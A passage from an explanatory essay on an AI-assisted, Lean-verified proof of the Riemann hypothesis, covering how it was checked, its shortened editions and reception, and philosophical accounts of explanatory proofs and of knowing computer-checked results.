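| Compilation of all 175,187 files | No errors | 16:43 |
| Lean's kernel, file by file | Accepted all of them | about 18:17 |
| nanoda, on the exported proof | Accepted after 28 minutes on 80 processor threads | 19:05 |
| con-leche, on the exported proof | Accepted 1,468,418 definitions and theorems in just over 3 minutes | 21:19 |
| lean4lean, file by file | Accepted all of them, five only after he raised a limit on the number of steps | about 21:55 |

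Older versions of two checkers could not process the proof because they did not support one kind of definition in it. This doesn't count against the proof, and a newer version of one of the checkers accepted it the same day. The exported proof is plain data that can't run commands, so malicious code in the release could not have interfered with the programs that checked it.

More than one checker can accept the same false proof, as two kernels did with July's false disproof of the Collatz conjecture. But the checkers con-leche and con-ron have been formally proved never to accept a false proof, provided that set theory is sound. Alpöge's proof could be wrong only if that guarantee failed and the other checkers, which different people wrote in different programming languages, all made a mistake on it too. This is stronger evidence than mathematicians have for most theorems in journals.

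The certificate covers only the Riemann hypothesis. The checkers also accepted the generalized version, but the Lean groups had not certified it as of 26 November, according to Naru News. Its formal statements came with the release, so they had not been vetted the same way. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through them clause by clause and finds that two of them depend on a strict inequality. For example, an L-function that gives odd numbers weight 1 and even numbers weight 0 equals the zeta function multiplied by 1 − 1/2^s. This factor is zero at infinitely many points with real part 0, so the statement must cover only zeros with real part greater than 0. If Alpöge had written "at least 0", the statement would have been false and Lean could not have accepted a proof of it.

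### What people know about the method

Alpöge's route starts from an easier version of the hypothesis, for *function fields*, which mathematicians proved in the twentieth century. According to Fukui, Alpöge set out to adapt a method that Sergei Stepanov had used for that case. To show that an equation does not have too many solutions, Stepanov constructed a function that is zero several times over at every solution, as (x − 1)³(x − 2)³ is zero three times over at 1 and at 2. That expression has degree 6, so it can have at most six zeros, counting repetitions. If it is zero three times over at each solution, there can be at most two solutions. Increasing the repetition without raising the degree in proportion lowers this limit.

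Mathematicians can find how often a zero of a function is repeated by differentiating the function. Whole numbers can't be differentiated, so Alpöge needed a substitute. He and Claude used *theta lifts*, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Each lift in a chain stands for one more repetition. Claude astonished Alpöge by proposing a chain of about √X lifts for a sum over the primes up to X, which is about a thousand lifts for the primes up to a million.

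*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated atlas by Bartosz Naskręcki, divides the argument into three steps:

1. The arithmetic step concerns certain weighted sums over primes. It shows that they exceed their expected values by at most about the square root of x, throughout stretches that run from some number Y to Y^(3/2). A stretch that starts at 10,000 would end at a million. There are such stretches beyond any point one cares to name.
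2. The analytic step shows that a zero to the right of Riemann's line would leave a trace in these stretches that the bound does not allow. So there are no zeros to the right.
3. The last step uses the mirror symmetry of the zeros. If there are none to the right of the line, there can't be any to the left.

According to the atlas, the second and third steps are well understood, and all the difficulty is in the first. So a number theorist can already explain why the bound implies the hypothesis, but explaining why the bound holds takes long chains of theta lifts and a good deal of modern number theory.

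Nobody has yet had to learn a new branch of mathematics to follow the Riemann proof. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador used Claude to sort the steps of five Lean proofs, including that of Fermat's last theorem, into 35 fields of mathematics. The Riemann proof spanned 12 fields, and 29 per cent of its links joined steps in different fields. Both figures were the highest of the five. Zador, a neuroscientist, warns that he isn't a mathematician and that the sorting was automatic and based partly on file names. Still, the figures suggest one reason the proof is hard to read even for specialists, since few people know all the fields it draws on.

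### Shorter and more readable versions

Much of the original code turned out to be unnecessary. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a new version that proves the same five theorems. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes a compact edition of about 76,000 lines and a readable one of about 300,000. The compact edition has 794 files, down from 175,187 in the original. On 26 November six kernels accepted it in a five-hour run.

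A person could read 76,000 lines in a few months, so length alone no longer rules out a full reading. But a shorter proof, though easier to check, is not necessarily easier to follow. Sernau's team needed four times as many lines for the edition meant for readers.

Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo, who had also run his own checks on both versions, published a guide written with Claude and two other AI models. The guide's second version, dated 22 November, has 265 pages and covers only the zeta function. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from a central inequality, an upper bound for a weighted sum over prime powers, together with two estimates that it proves from published theorems. It reduces the inequality to thirteen numbered hypotheses instead of proving it, and notes which facts it takes from the Lean code. It also works through the simplest case in full.

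Other accounts followed within days. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) lists Rubinstein's 45-page outline of the shortened proof and a 73-page account by Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University, which states exactly which steps it still takes on trust. Fukui mentions a unit-by-unit reading of the compact edition by AI agents, which no human had yet refereed.

Alpöge published no paper, so at first there was no written argument that could differ from the code, as OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper differed from its code. The later guides could differ in the same way. Lean has checked the theorem but not Rubinstein's thirteen hypotheses as he words them, so compiling the code doesn't show that each one is correct. Someone still has to match them to the code or prove them separately.

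Many mathematicians were interested in an explanation. Hundreds crowded into the main lecture theatre when the number theorist Jack Thorne gave a talk about the proof in Cambridge on 1 December, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

AI-assisted work on two problems about fluids appeared the same day as the Riemann proof. Torres reports that Terence Tao ranked the three, as they stood that day, by how "digested" they were, meaning how far people had turned them into something they could follow. One of the fluid results had a readable proof, and the other had a readable but incomplete one. The Riemann proof came last because it existed only in Lean. Programmers call work they have put off "technical debt", and one could similarly call the work of explaining this theorem an *understanding debt*. By early December the guides had partly explained the proof.

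Within ten days, the company Axiom had extended the proof's method to the corresponding hypothesis for whole families of number systems, though according to McBurnett the extension still depended on three published theorems that nobody had yet formalised for it. Applying an argument to new cases is normally a sign that someone understands it. When a company does this with AI systems, it shows that the method can be reused, but it is less clear that any person understands the method.

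### Masullo's proof without AI

On the same day as Alpöge's release, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo that also claimed to prove the generalized hypothesis. In *Hurried Announcement*, Vakil (2026) wrote that the work was "all human, with no AI". The mathematician Brian Conrad had been studying it closely for months and had given Masullo extensive comments. They had planned to spend a year polishing it before announcing anything, but after Alpöge's release it seemed best to publish the draft at once.

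About eight hours later, Torres reports, Vakil added that several people had found problems with the help of AI models. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that by 25 November Masullo himself considered the manuscript far from ready. A public project of about ninety people, working with AI coding agents, then formalised the manuscript in Lean. By the end of the month, McBurnett writes, they had found 293 statements that were false as printed. Some of these may be easy to correct, but the project also showed that the whole argument rests on one step equivalent to the hypothesis itself.

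Masullo's manuscript therefore does not prove the hypothesis. Alpöge's proof implies that the disputed step is true, but relying on that proof for the step would make the other 940 pages pointless, so Masullo would have to prove the step separately.

The mistake in Kempe's short proof of the four-colour theorem went unnoticed for eleven years. People found the main gap in Masullo's very long proof in less than two weeks, after an expert had read it for months and thought it was going well. Masullo had written for human readers, so people could discuss his ideas from the first day, but this didn't make the ideas correct. With Alpöge's proof, people could rely on the theorem from the second day but had to wait for the ideas behind it.

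### Correctness, acceptance and the prize

The Lean and Mathlib communities declared "full confidence" in the proof and congratulated Alpöge. They looked forward to other mathematicians explaining its new ideas, and did not say that the code explained anything. Buzzard, whose questions they had used, said a few days later, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". McBurnett quotes this as a good description of a strange situation. Buzzard's remark is consistent with the certificate, because none of the four questions is about why the theorem is true.

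The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution to the problem, wants human understanding as well as a certificate. In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), published on 4 December, the institute calls the announcement "a moment of enormous historic significance" and doesn't question the proof, but it expects the path to "the required state of rigorous human understanding" to be arduous. The prize rules date from when computers and formal proofs played a much smaller part in mathematics. The institute says the principles behind them still hold, and that they concern both correctness and "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding".

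The Clay Mathematics Institute has therefore neither awarded nor refused the prize. Its position is easier to defend if the prize rewards an advance in human understanding, which is how the institute describes the purpose of the problems. There would be little reason to wait if the prize were only for settling whether the hypothesis is true. The institute does not say how much understanding is enough or how many people must have it. Most mathematicians have never followed the whole proof of Fermat's last theorem and accept it because specialists have.

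The Association for Human Mathematics, a group of mathematicians critical of the AI companies, was more hostile. Its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) objects that the release put technical validity above accountability, clarity and understanding. It argues that the hypothesis was valuable because it guided the development of large areas of mathematics, and that the new proof does not advance understanding in the same way. It also says that no mathematician can confirm "with full certainty" that the proof is correct, and that AI companies now hold too much power over research.

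The association wrote this on the day of the release, before the certification. Its point about certainty has not held up well, unless the association was asking for a degree of certainty that no long proof can offer. Its remarks about understanding were accurate on 20 November, and much of what it said still applied two weeks later, although the guides have since made progress. It is too early to judge whether the proof will guide research as the open problem did, but Axiom's extension is a sign that it may.

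The complaint about dependence on companies applies more to explaining the proof than to checking it. Sutherland and Rubinstein both ran their checks with Claude Code, an Anthropic product, but the results came from checkers that anyone can run without it. AI models drafted most of the guides to the proof, however, and no checker can test whether an explanation is good.

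## What makes a proof explanatory

When Buzzard said that nobody knew why the Riemann hypothesis was true, he took it for granted that a correct proof can leave this question open. Most mathematicians would agree, but it is hard to say what a proof needs if it is to show why a theorem holds. Philosophers often approach the problem through a much easier theorem, the formula for the sum of the first n whole numbers:

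1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2

The first hundred numbers, for example, add up to 100 × 101/2, or 5,050.

### Two proofs of one formula

One proof is by *induction*, which means proving a statement for 1 and then showing that if it holds for any number, it also holds for the next. For n = 1 the formula gives 1 × 2/2 = 1, which is right. Now suppose that it holds for n. Adding the next number, n + 1, to both sides gives a new total of

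n(n + 1)/2 + (n + 1) = (n + 1)(n + 2)/2

This is what the formula gives for n + 1. So it holds for 2 because it holds for 1, for 3 because it holds for 2, and so on.

The other proof writes the sum twice, the second time in reverse:

S = 1 + 2 + … + (n − 1) + n

S = n + (n − 1) + … + 2 + 1

Each column adds up to n + 1 and there are n columns, so 2S = n(n + 1) and S = n(n + 1)/2.

Many people find that only the second proof explains the formula. It shows where each part comes from. There are n columns, each adding up to n + 1, and you divide by 2 because you wrote the sum twice. In the induction, you have to know the formula before you start, and the algebra then confirms it. D'Alessandro's *Explanation in Mathematics* reports that in 1990 the education researcher Gila Hanna made a similar comparison between the induction and a picture made of dots. In one such picture, two triangles of dots,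 each with rows of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to n, fit together into a rectangle with n rows of n + 1 dots.

Hanna distinguished proofs that only prove from proofs that also explain. In 1993 the mathematician Reuben Hersh argued that the purpose of a proof is to convince qualified judges in research and to explain in the classroom. But research mathematicians want explanations too. D'Alessandro quotes the number theorist Fernando Gouvêa, who points out that mathematicians keep finding new proofs of theorems they already know to be true because they want to know why they are true.

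The philosophers Philip Kitcher and James Robert Brown have both defended inductive proofs like this one as explanatory, Brown on the ground that the step from n to n + 1 best characterises the whole numbers. In 2009 the philosopher Marc Lange tried to settle the matter with an argument that D’Alessandro reconstructs. The induction can also start at 5, where the formula correctly gives 15. The step upwards is the same as before. Subtracting n from the sum of the first n numbers leaves (n − 1)n/2, the right total for n − 1, so the induction also works downwards and proves the formula for every number. If the usual induction explains the formula, the case of 1 helps to explain the case of 5, and if the new one does too, the case of 5 helps to explain the case of 1. Two facts can't explain each other, so Lange concluded that neither proof explains anything.

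Alan Baker replied that the two inductions may not be equally explanatory, because the one that starts at 5 needs an extra part. This reply blocks Lange's conclusion but gives no reason to think that the usual induction explains the formula.

### Steiner's characterising properties

Mark Steiner proposed a general test for explanatory proofs in 1978. It relies on what he called a *characterising property*, which Weber and Verhoeven (2002), in *Explanatory Proofs in Mathematics*, define as one "unique to a given entity or structure within a family". For Steiner, an explanatory proof uses such a property of an object the theorem mentions, and makes it evident that the result depends on it. If you replace the object with another from the same family, the original theorem should fail, and the same idea should lead to a new theorem about the new object.

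The reversed sum passes this test. If the odd numbers 1, 3, 5 and so on replace the whole numbers, each column adds up to 2n, and the same argument shows that the first n odd numbers add up to n². With the squares 1, 4 and 9, the columns add up to 10, 8 and 10, so the method no longer works. The formula evidently depends on the numbers increasing in equal steps.

Steiner thought that proofs by induction usually don't explain their theorems, because the theorem already has to appear at the start of the inductive step. To prove by induction that the first n odd numbers add up to n², you first have to guess that the sum is n².

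Lange (2016), in *Explanatory Proofs and Beautiful Proofs*, gives an induction that can be adapted to similar theorems. It proves that the product of any three consecutive whole numbers is divisible by 6, which the first case, 1 × 2 × 3 = 6, suggests. For four numbers, the first case is 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 = 24, which suggests that such products are divisible by 24, and an induction proves it. Yet Lange finds the induction less explanatory than the simple observation that, of any three consecutive numbers, at least one is even and exactly one is a multiple of 3.

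Other proofs seem explanatory but don't lead to new theorems. Michael Resnik and David Kushner's example was the standard proof of the intermediate value theorem. According to the theorem, a continuous curve that starts below zero and ends above it must equal zero somewhere in between. They thought that if any proof is explanatory, this one is. But the theorem fails if only fractions are allowed, because x² − 2 is negative at 1 and positive at 2, yet no fraction makes it zero. The proof doesn't lead to a replacement theorem for that case.

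Weber and Verhoeven try to repair Steiner's account by looking at pairs of proofs. In a triangle with sides a, b and c, where θ is the angle opposite c,

c² = a² + b² − 2ab cos θ

If θ is a right angle, its cosine is 0, so c² = a² + b², which is Pythagoras's theorem. If θ is obtuse, its cosine is negative, so c² is greater than a² + b². Together, the two proofs explain why right-angled and obtuse triangles differ, although Weber and Verhoeven argue that neither proof does so alone. The repair works for questions about why one class of objects has a property that another lacks. But someone who asks why the intermediate value theorem holds need not be comparing two classes.

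### Kitcher's unification

Kitcher judges a proof by its place in mathematics as a whole. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mathematical Explanation* (2008) describes his theory, which he developed mainly for science. The theory starts with K, the set of all statements people accept, some of which can be derived from others in many ways. Kitcher's *explanatory store*, E(K), is the collection of derivations that best balances using few patterns of argument against reaching many conclusions. The patterns must also be stringent, meaning that they put strict conditions on an argument's form. An argument explains its conclusion if it belongs to this collection.

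Induction does well by this standard, since a single pattern proves theorems in nearly every part of mathematics. Reversing a sum proves far fewer. One could object that induction is not very stringent, because it leaves open how to get from n to n + 1. But even if both patterns belong in the explanatory store, Kitcher's account gives no obvious reason to prefer the reversed sum. This would not have troubled Kitcher, who thought that proofs by induction are explanatory.

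Lange objects that some widely applicable methods are the least explanatory. Suppose you mark two points on one sloping side of a symmetrical trapezoid and the matching points on the other, then join them crosswise. The two lines have the same length. You can prove this by giving every point coordinates and working through the algebra. The same method proves many other theorems, but the calculation doesn't single out the trapezoid's symmetry. If you instead fold the trapezoid along its axis of symmetry, one line lands on the other, and you can see why they are equal.

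Johannes Hafner and Paolo Mancosu found a similar conflict in research mathematics. They studied *real closed fields*, number systems with the same basic algebra as the real numbers. Mathematicians can prove a theorem for the real numbers and then use a general principle to transfer it to all the other systems. Gregory Brumfiel refused to do this in his book on the subject because such proofs "might logically prove a result, but they do not explain it". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hafner and Mancosu compared three methods of proof in this field and found that Kitcher's account contradicted mathematicians' judgements about which ones are explanatory.

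Kitcher's account is more convincing for whole theories. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, contrasts two treatments of equations of the fifth degree and higher. Niels Henrik Abel proved that no general formula built from ordinary arithmetic and roots can solve them. Évariste Galois then connected whether an equation can be solved this way with the symmetries among its solutions. Mathematicians have largely forgotten Abel's original proof, but they use Galois's ideas throughout algebra. Galois's theory made the fact that Abel had established part of a much larger pattern.

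### Lange's outstanding features

For Lange, whether a proof is explanatory depends on what is striking about the theorem. If a theorem has a striking feature, such as symmetry, simplicity or coverage of many cases at once, an explanatory proof derives the theorem from a similar feature of the problem.

One of his examples uses the keys 1 to 9 on a calculator. Typing the digits of any row, column or diagonal forwards and then backwards gives a six-digit number, such as 123321. All sixteen such numbers are divisible by 37. Dividing each one by 37 proves this but makes it look like a coincidence. A better proof uses the fact that the three digits always have the form a, a + d and a + 2d. The whole number is therefore 1221 × (91a + 10d), and 1221 is 3 × 11 × 37. This proof explains the result because it treats all sixteen numbers alike.

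Lange compares the reversed sum with a proof that pairs the first number with the last, the second with the second-last and so on. If n is even, there are n/2 pairs, each adding up to n + 1. If n is odd, there are (n − 1)/2 such pairs, and the middle number, (n + 1)/2, is left over. Both calculations give n(n + 1)/2, but this proof makes their agreement look like a coincidence. The reversed sum shows that they agree because the numbers are always balanced around (n + 1)/2, whether or not that is one of them. The induction has to deal with 1 separately, but it comes close to treating every case alike, so in 2016 Lange allowed such proofs some explanatory value.

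On this account, there is nothing to explain about some theorems. The integral of x³ − 5x + 2 from 1 to 3 is 4, and Lange thinks it makes no sense to ask for a further reason once someone has calculated it. Other facts are striking but have no explanation. The number e begins 2.718281828, and mathematicians regard the repeated 1828 as a coincidence.

Critics have questioned how much symmetry contributes to the explanations in Lange's examples. Otávio Bueno and a co-author doubt that his treatment of equations with complex solutions involves a real symmetry. Intellectual Mathematics' *Critique of Lange's theory of explanation* proposes that explanatory proofs differ from others in their "cognisability", roughly how well a mind can take them in. Different readers may also notice different features of a theorem, and Lange accepts that beings who noticed other features ought to regard other proofs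 as explanatory. He also claims to describe only one common way that proofs explain. Within that limit, his account handles the two proofs of the sum formula best, because it gives a clear reason to prefer the reversed sum while allowing that the induction might explain something.

### Whether mathematicians agree

Resnik and Kushner doubted that there is an objective difference for such accounts to capture. In their view, every proof answers why its theorem is true, and some also answer further questions. The more of these questions a proof can help answer, the more explanatory it is. Lange replies that a proof doesn't become an explanation just because somebody wants it. For example, you might want to see all sixteen divisions by 37 and then be more curious about why none of them leaves a remainder.

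If explanation were only a matter of taste, we would expect mathematicians to disagree about it. Inglis and Aberdein (2014), in *Diversity in Proof Appraisal*, asked 112 mathematicians to rate a short proof from a well-known collection of elegant ones. The proof shows that if finitely many points do not all lie on one line, some line passes through exactly two of them. One group of 51 found it beautiful, precise and useful, while another group of 36 rated it low on all three. The survey did not ask directly whether the proof was explanatory. Instead, Inglis and Aberdein relied on an earlier study in which mathematicians tended to call a proof explanatory if they also found it useful, precise and not too intricate.

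In a later study, *Mathematicians’ assessments of the explanatory value of proofs*, Mejía Ramos, Evans and colleagues (2021) put the question directly to 38 mathematicians, showing them pairs of proofs of the same theorem and asking which was the better explanation. People are usually better at comparing two things than at rating one by itself. The mathematicians’ choices agreed extremely closely, though some conflicted with what philosophers had written about certain types of proof.

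This is better evidence about explanation than the earlier survey, and it counts against the idea that each mathematician is expressing a private taste. It doesn't show that explanation is an objective property of proofs, since people with similar training may share preferences. It also covers only one theorem, and people can agree on which of two proofs explains more without agreeing that either explains enough.

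### Three machine proofs

The four-colour proof does better on Steiner's test than one might expect. It relies on the fact that the charges in a flat triangulated network add up to 12, so some point must have degree 5 or less. On a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, they add up to 0, which guarantees only a point of degree 6 or less. Seven colours always leave one free for such a point, so seven are enough for any map on a torus, and some maps there need all seven. A reader can see how the surface affects the number of colours. But for flat maps this argument shows only that six are enough, and Kempe's chains reduce that to five. The long calculations needed to get from five to four give no comparable reason.

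D'Alessandro reports that Paul Seymour, who helped write the 1997 proof, still wanted to know what feature of flat networks makes four colours enough. Lange's account supports his complaint, because the theorem is strikingly simple and covers every map, while the proof tests hundreds of patterns one at a time. Kitcher's account is more favourable to the proof, since the same kind of test works for all the patterns and mathematicians have used discharging to prove many other theorems about colouring. The main obstacle to understanding is the proof's lack of structure. Specialists know the overall plan, but someone who followed all 633 calculations would still not learn what the patterns have in common.

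The 200-terabyte log for Pythagorean triples is much longer, and would take about 380,000 years to read at a thousand characters a minute. But a shorter log would not necessarily explain more. For the equation a + b = c, with a and b different, six cases are enough to show that no colouring works for the numbers 1 to 9. You can check them in a few minutes and still not know why the limit is 9 instead of 10. The cases also don't help you find the new limit if you change the equation, so by Steiner's test this short proof is no more explanatory than the huge one.

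Leng's later proof of the same theorem shows that the lack of explanation was due to the log. The proof counts matching pairs and reaches a contradiction with two colours but not with three, so a reader can see how the result depends on the number of colours. It doesn't explain the figure of 7,825, but on Lange's account there may be nothing to explain unless someone finds a striking feature of that number.

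Much of the difficulty of the Riemann proof comes from readers' lack of experience with its combination of ideas from several fields, which they can gain by studying. The compact edition is short enough to read, and people can describe the proof's structure. Mathematicians had a similar problem with Galois's work. In 1831 Siméon Denis Poisson reported to the French Academy of Sciences that Galois's argument was not clear enough for him to judge. The argument appeared in print only in 1846, and students now learn Galois theory at university.

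Under the Riemann hypothesis, the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function lie exactly on the axis of their mirror symmetry. The symmetry alone can't be the reason, because a function that Harold Davenport and Hans Heilbronn described in 1936 has a similar symmetry but also has zeros off the line. Unlike the zeta function, it is not a product with one factor for each prime. An explanation of the hypothesis should therefore show how the primes keep the zeros on the line, and where the argument fails for Davenport and Heilbronn's function. Alpöge's proof uses the primes in its first and hardest step, so an explanation is likely to come from that step.

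Whether the proof was already explanatory when it was released depends on what "explanatory" means. Mejía Ramos and colleagues describe a distinction between *ontic* accounts, on which a proof can explain a theorem even if nobody understands it, and *epistemic* accounts, on which it has to give a particular person understanding. On an ontic account such as Steiner's, the Riemann proof may have contained an explanation from the start, which the people writing guides are trying to find. On an epistemic account, the proof becomes explanatory for each reader who comes to understand it. Buzzard's remark fits both accounts, since he said only that people didn't know why the theorem was true.

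A reader can learn unfamiliar material by studying, and can sometimes wait for a shorter version of a long proof. Neither studying nor waiting helps much if the proof is a list of unconnected cases. Somebody then has to find a new idea, as Leng did with ChatGPT.

### Theorems with no short proof

A shorter proof may not exist, at least within a given formal system. For any limit on proof length that can be calculated from the length of the theorem, some theorems have only longer proofs. Otherwise a computer could decide whether any statement was a theorem by trying every possible proof up to the limit. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed that no program can decide in every case whether a statement is provable, even in basic logic. The same is true of the systems mathematicians use for arithmetic.

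In the same year, Kurt Gödel announced that moving to a stronger system can shorten proofs enormously. He compared a series of systems in which the first deals with whole numbers, the second adds sets of whole numbers, the third adds sets of those sets, and so on. For any rule f that calculates one number from another, some theorems provable in both one system and the next have a proof of length k in the stronger system but only proofs longer than f(k) in the weaker one. If f(k) is 2^k, for instance, a proof of a hundred lines in the stronger system may replace one of more than 10^30 lines in the weaker one.

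A statement of the kind Gödel used shows how a short statement can be provable but have only very long proofs. Let T be a system for arithmetic, and let G be the statement "G has no proof in T with fewer than 10^100 symbols". Assume that T proves no false statements. If G had such a short proof, G would be false, and T would have proved a false statement. So G is true. G also has a proof in T, which checks every string of fewer than 10^100 symbols and shows that none is a proof of G. But because G is true, any proof of it in T has at least 10^100 symbols, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

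The argument that G is true takes only a few sentences and explains why it is true. It is short because it assumes that T proves nothing false, which a stronger system can prove but T cannot. A theorem with no short proof in one system can therefore have a short explanation in another. An explanation may not have to be a proof. D'Alessandro argues this in *Mathematical Explanation Beyond Explanatory Proof*, using Galois's theory as his main example.

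These results show that some theorems have no short proof, but not that any of the computer-proved theorems is one of them. G was constructed to have no short proof, and nobody has shown that the four-colour theorem or the limit of 7,825 lacks one. Heule and Kullmann suspected that the two-colour theorem about Pythagorean triples had no proof short enough for a person to read, but it turned out to have a seven-page proof. A short proof also doesn't have to explain anything, as Cole's multiplication shows.

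Some theorems of a fixed formal system have no readable proof within it. A mathematician who wants a shorter proof of one of these theorems has to move to a stronger system and then decide whether to believe its extra assumptions.

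## Whether we can know results that no person can check

Mathematicians say they know that four colours are enough for any map, although no person has gone through all the calculations that prove it. Philosophers disagree about whether this counts as knowledge, and the answer depends partly on what exactly nobody can follow.

### Epistemic opacity

Most later writers start from a definition that the philosopher Paul Humphreys gave in 2009. A process is *epistemically opaque* to a person at a given time if the person does not then know every element of it that bears on whether to believe its result. It is *essentially* opaque if the person, being human, could never know all of them. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, point out that it is logically possible for people to follow any finite calculation, however long. "Never" must therefore refer to the limits of human time and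 mental capacity.

Opacity in this sense depends on the person and the date. Haken knew things about the 1976 proof that a reader of the microfiche did not. The Riemann proof was opaque to everyone, including Alpöge, on 20 November 2026, but within a week there was an edition short enough to read. The definition also excludes anything irrelevant to the result. For example, nobody needs to know how Cole found his factors, because multiplying them is enough to check his result.

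| Result | Process that supports it | Do people know the method? | Could one person follow every step? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-colour theorem | Testing patterns for reducibility | Yes | No |
| Chess endgames | Working back from checkmate | Yes | No |
| Colouring limit of 7,825 | Checking the log | Yes | No |
| OpenAI's papers with Lean code | Checking the code | Yes | Only for short proofs |
| Riemann hypothesis | Checking the code | Yes | Perhaps the 76,000 lines, but not all the kernel's steps |
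| Moves by Go and chess programs | Evaluating positions with a network | Only the arithmetic | No |
| Predictions about proteins and storms | Running a network | Only the arithmetic | No |

The proofs and the endgames have too many steps for a person to check. Someone with a perfect memory and several hundred thousand years could check the theorem by reading the Pythagorean log. But that reader could also repeat every multiplication in KataGo's network and still not learn why it misjudges rings. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, argues that some opacity does not come from people's limitations.

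### An argument against knowing these theorems

A sceptic can argue like this:

1. To know a theorem by proof, a person has to grasp the proof.
2. Nobody grasps the proof that the colouring fails at 7,825.
3. So people who believe that theorem rely on someone's word or on an experiment with a computer.
4. Neither gives mathematical knowledge.

Tymoczko accepted something like the first three steps but thought people still had knowledge of an empirical kind. Benjamin Friedman, writing in Proofs and Prompts, is stricter. He believes theorems that Lean has checked but calls this belief "basically an appeal to authority". As a methodological sceptic, he does not consider himself to know OpenAI's results until he has studied them and convinced himself.

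Tyler Burge argued that a person can know a theorem without holding its whole proof in mind. A mathematician halfway through a long argument might recall having proved a lemma that morning. She is right to rely on that memory without testing it first, unless she has a reason to distrust it. She infers the theorem from the reasoning she remembers, and the fact that she remembers it is not one of her premises. Burge concluded that people can rely on memory and still know a theorem a priori. He called memory a *rational resource*, unlike a thermometer, which people use to learn things they can't work out by reasoning alone. He extended the idea to other people's word and to computers.

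In *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, Duede and Davey (2024) defend Burge's view of the four-colour proof. They argue that Appel and Haken's program did what Appel and Haken would have done themselves, only faster, and that the two could in principle have said at any moment which case it was testing and how. Duede and Davey call such a program *mathematically transparent*, even though its calculations are too long for anyone to survey. They describe the program as colouring 1,834 graphs, when it actually tested patterns for reducibility, but their argument still applies.

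Burge's entitlement lasts only as long as there is no particular reason for doubt. Mathematicians in 1977 knew that programs often had bugs, so they tested this one. Duede and Davey reply that such tests show only that the computer is carrying out the intended reasoning, and that the reasoning itself is still the ground for believing the theorem. This may keep the knowledge a priori, but someone deciding whether to rely on the theorem still needs the test results.

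The defence doesn't cover every computer. Burge imagined a mathematical genius whose explanations nobody could follow. If the genius had always been right, people would have a good inductive reason to believe the next claim, but Duede and Davey deny that this would be mathematical knowledge. They take the same view of a trained network that has never wrongly classified a graph as four-colourable. Its users don't know what method it follows, so it can't be doing their reasoning for them.

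People can still gain knowledge from an opaque system if they can check what it produces. For example, researchers used a language model to write programs that build *cap sets*, sets of points in a certain kind of grid with no three in a line. One program built a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, beating the previous record of 496. Any two points in this grid are in line with exactly one other point, so checking the set means confirming, for each of its 130,816 pairs, that the third point is not in the set.

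### Separating the search from the check

In 2007 Konstantine Arkoudas and Selmer Bringsjord made a similar argument about proofs too long to check by hand. Finding such a proof may take an enormous amount of specialised software, but nobody has to trust that software if one small checker, the same for every theorem, can check the proof. Their main example was Gonthier's proof of the four-colour theorem. They thought that a proof checked this way justifies belief in much the same way as one a person can survey.

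On their argument, the second premise is still true but matters less. Nobody grasps every step in the log for Pythagorean triples, but a person can grasp how the checker tests a line and why a log that passes proves the theorem. Duede and Davey apply this to AI. A transparent checker might confirm that inference 15,435 correctly derives B from "A" and "if A, then B", as a human referee would. When it reports no errors, people learn that a correct proof exists, and therefore that the theorem is true, even if an opaque language model wrote the proof.

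This fits the Riemann proof well, except that Duede and Davey imagine a checker that works exactly as a person would, while Lean's kernel contains complicated bookkeeping that few of its users could reproduce. The kernel is therefore only partly transparent, and its most serious bug of 2026 was in a part that is hard to follow.

### Relying on a reliable process

Durán and Formanek challenge the last step of the sceptic's argument. They start from Alvin Goldman's *process reliabilism*, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman compared such a process to a good espresso machine. If a reliable machine makes you a good cup today, the next cup will probably be good too. You can't expect that from a bad machine that happened to make one good cup.

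Durán and Formanek call their version *computational reliabilism* and developed it for computer simulations. It differs from Goldman's in requiring researchers to give reasons for thinking the process reliable. These can come from four sources:

- *Verification and validation* means testing whether the program solves its equations correctly and whether the results match measurements.
- *Robustness analysis* compares different models. Two simulations of an influenza epidemic in Italy agreed closely on when infections would peak, although one followed individuals and the other divided the world into areas around airports. The second infected 5 to 10 per cent more of the population, because it assumed that people mix evenly.
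- Researchers can draw on the history of earlier programs and techniques, including the failures.
- Experts can judge the assumptions and whether the results are plausible. Durán and Formanek consider this a weak source by itself.

Durán (2025) extends the theory to machine learning, as an alternative to requiring that people can see how an algorithm works. The theory would justify many beliefs based on AlphaFold, which has passed blind tests, or on a checked proof. It does not make those beliefs a priori, but that may not matter to someone who wants to know whether a theorem is true.

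It is hard to decide which process has to be reliable, a difficulty philosophers call the generality problem. KataGo's estimates are reliable in ordinary games but badly wrong in many positions with rings. Whether a belief based on one of these estimates is justified depends on which group of positions you count, and a user who doesn't know why the program fails can't tell which group matters. The problem is less serious for a proof checker, because people know which rules it should apply to every proof.

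Another objection, from Humphreys, is that a process can nearly always be right and still make rare errors so serious that people should stop relying on it. Durán has since proposed extra conditions to guard against such errors. These conditions are especially important in mathematics, because a single accepted contradiction lets people prove any statement.

Reliability alone may not provide understanding or moral justification. Alvarado (2024), in *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, distinguishes between getting round opacity, justifying beliefs and reassuring people that they can trust a technology. A model's good record can justify forecasters' beliefs about storms even if they don't know how the model works. Smart, James and colleagues argue that some uses of a model also need a moral justification, which has to come from sound human procedures around it. Moral justification hardly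 matters for the number 7,825, but it would matter if officials relied on a model to decide whether to evacuate a city.

### Who checks the checker?

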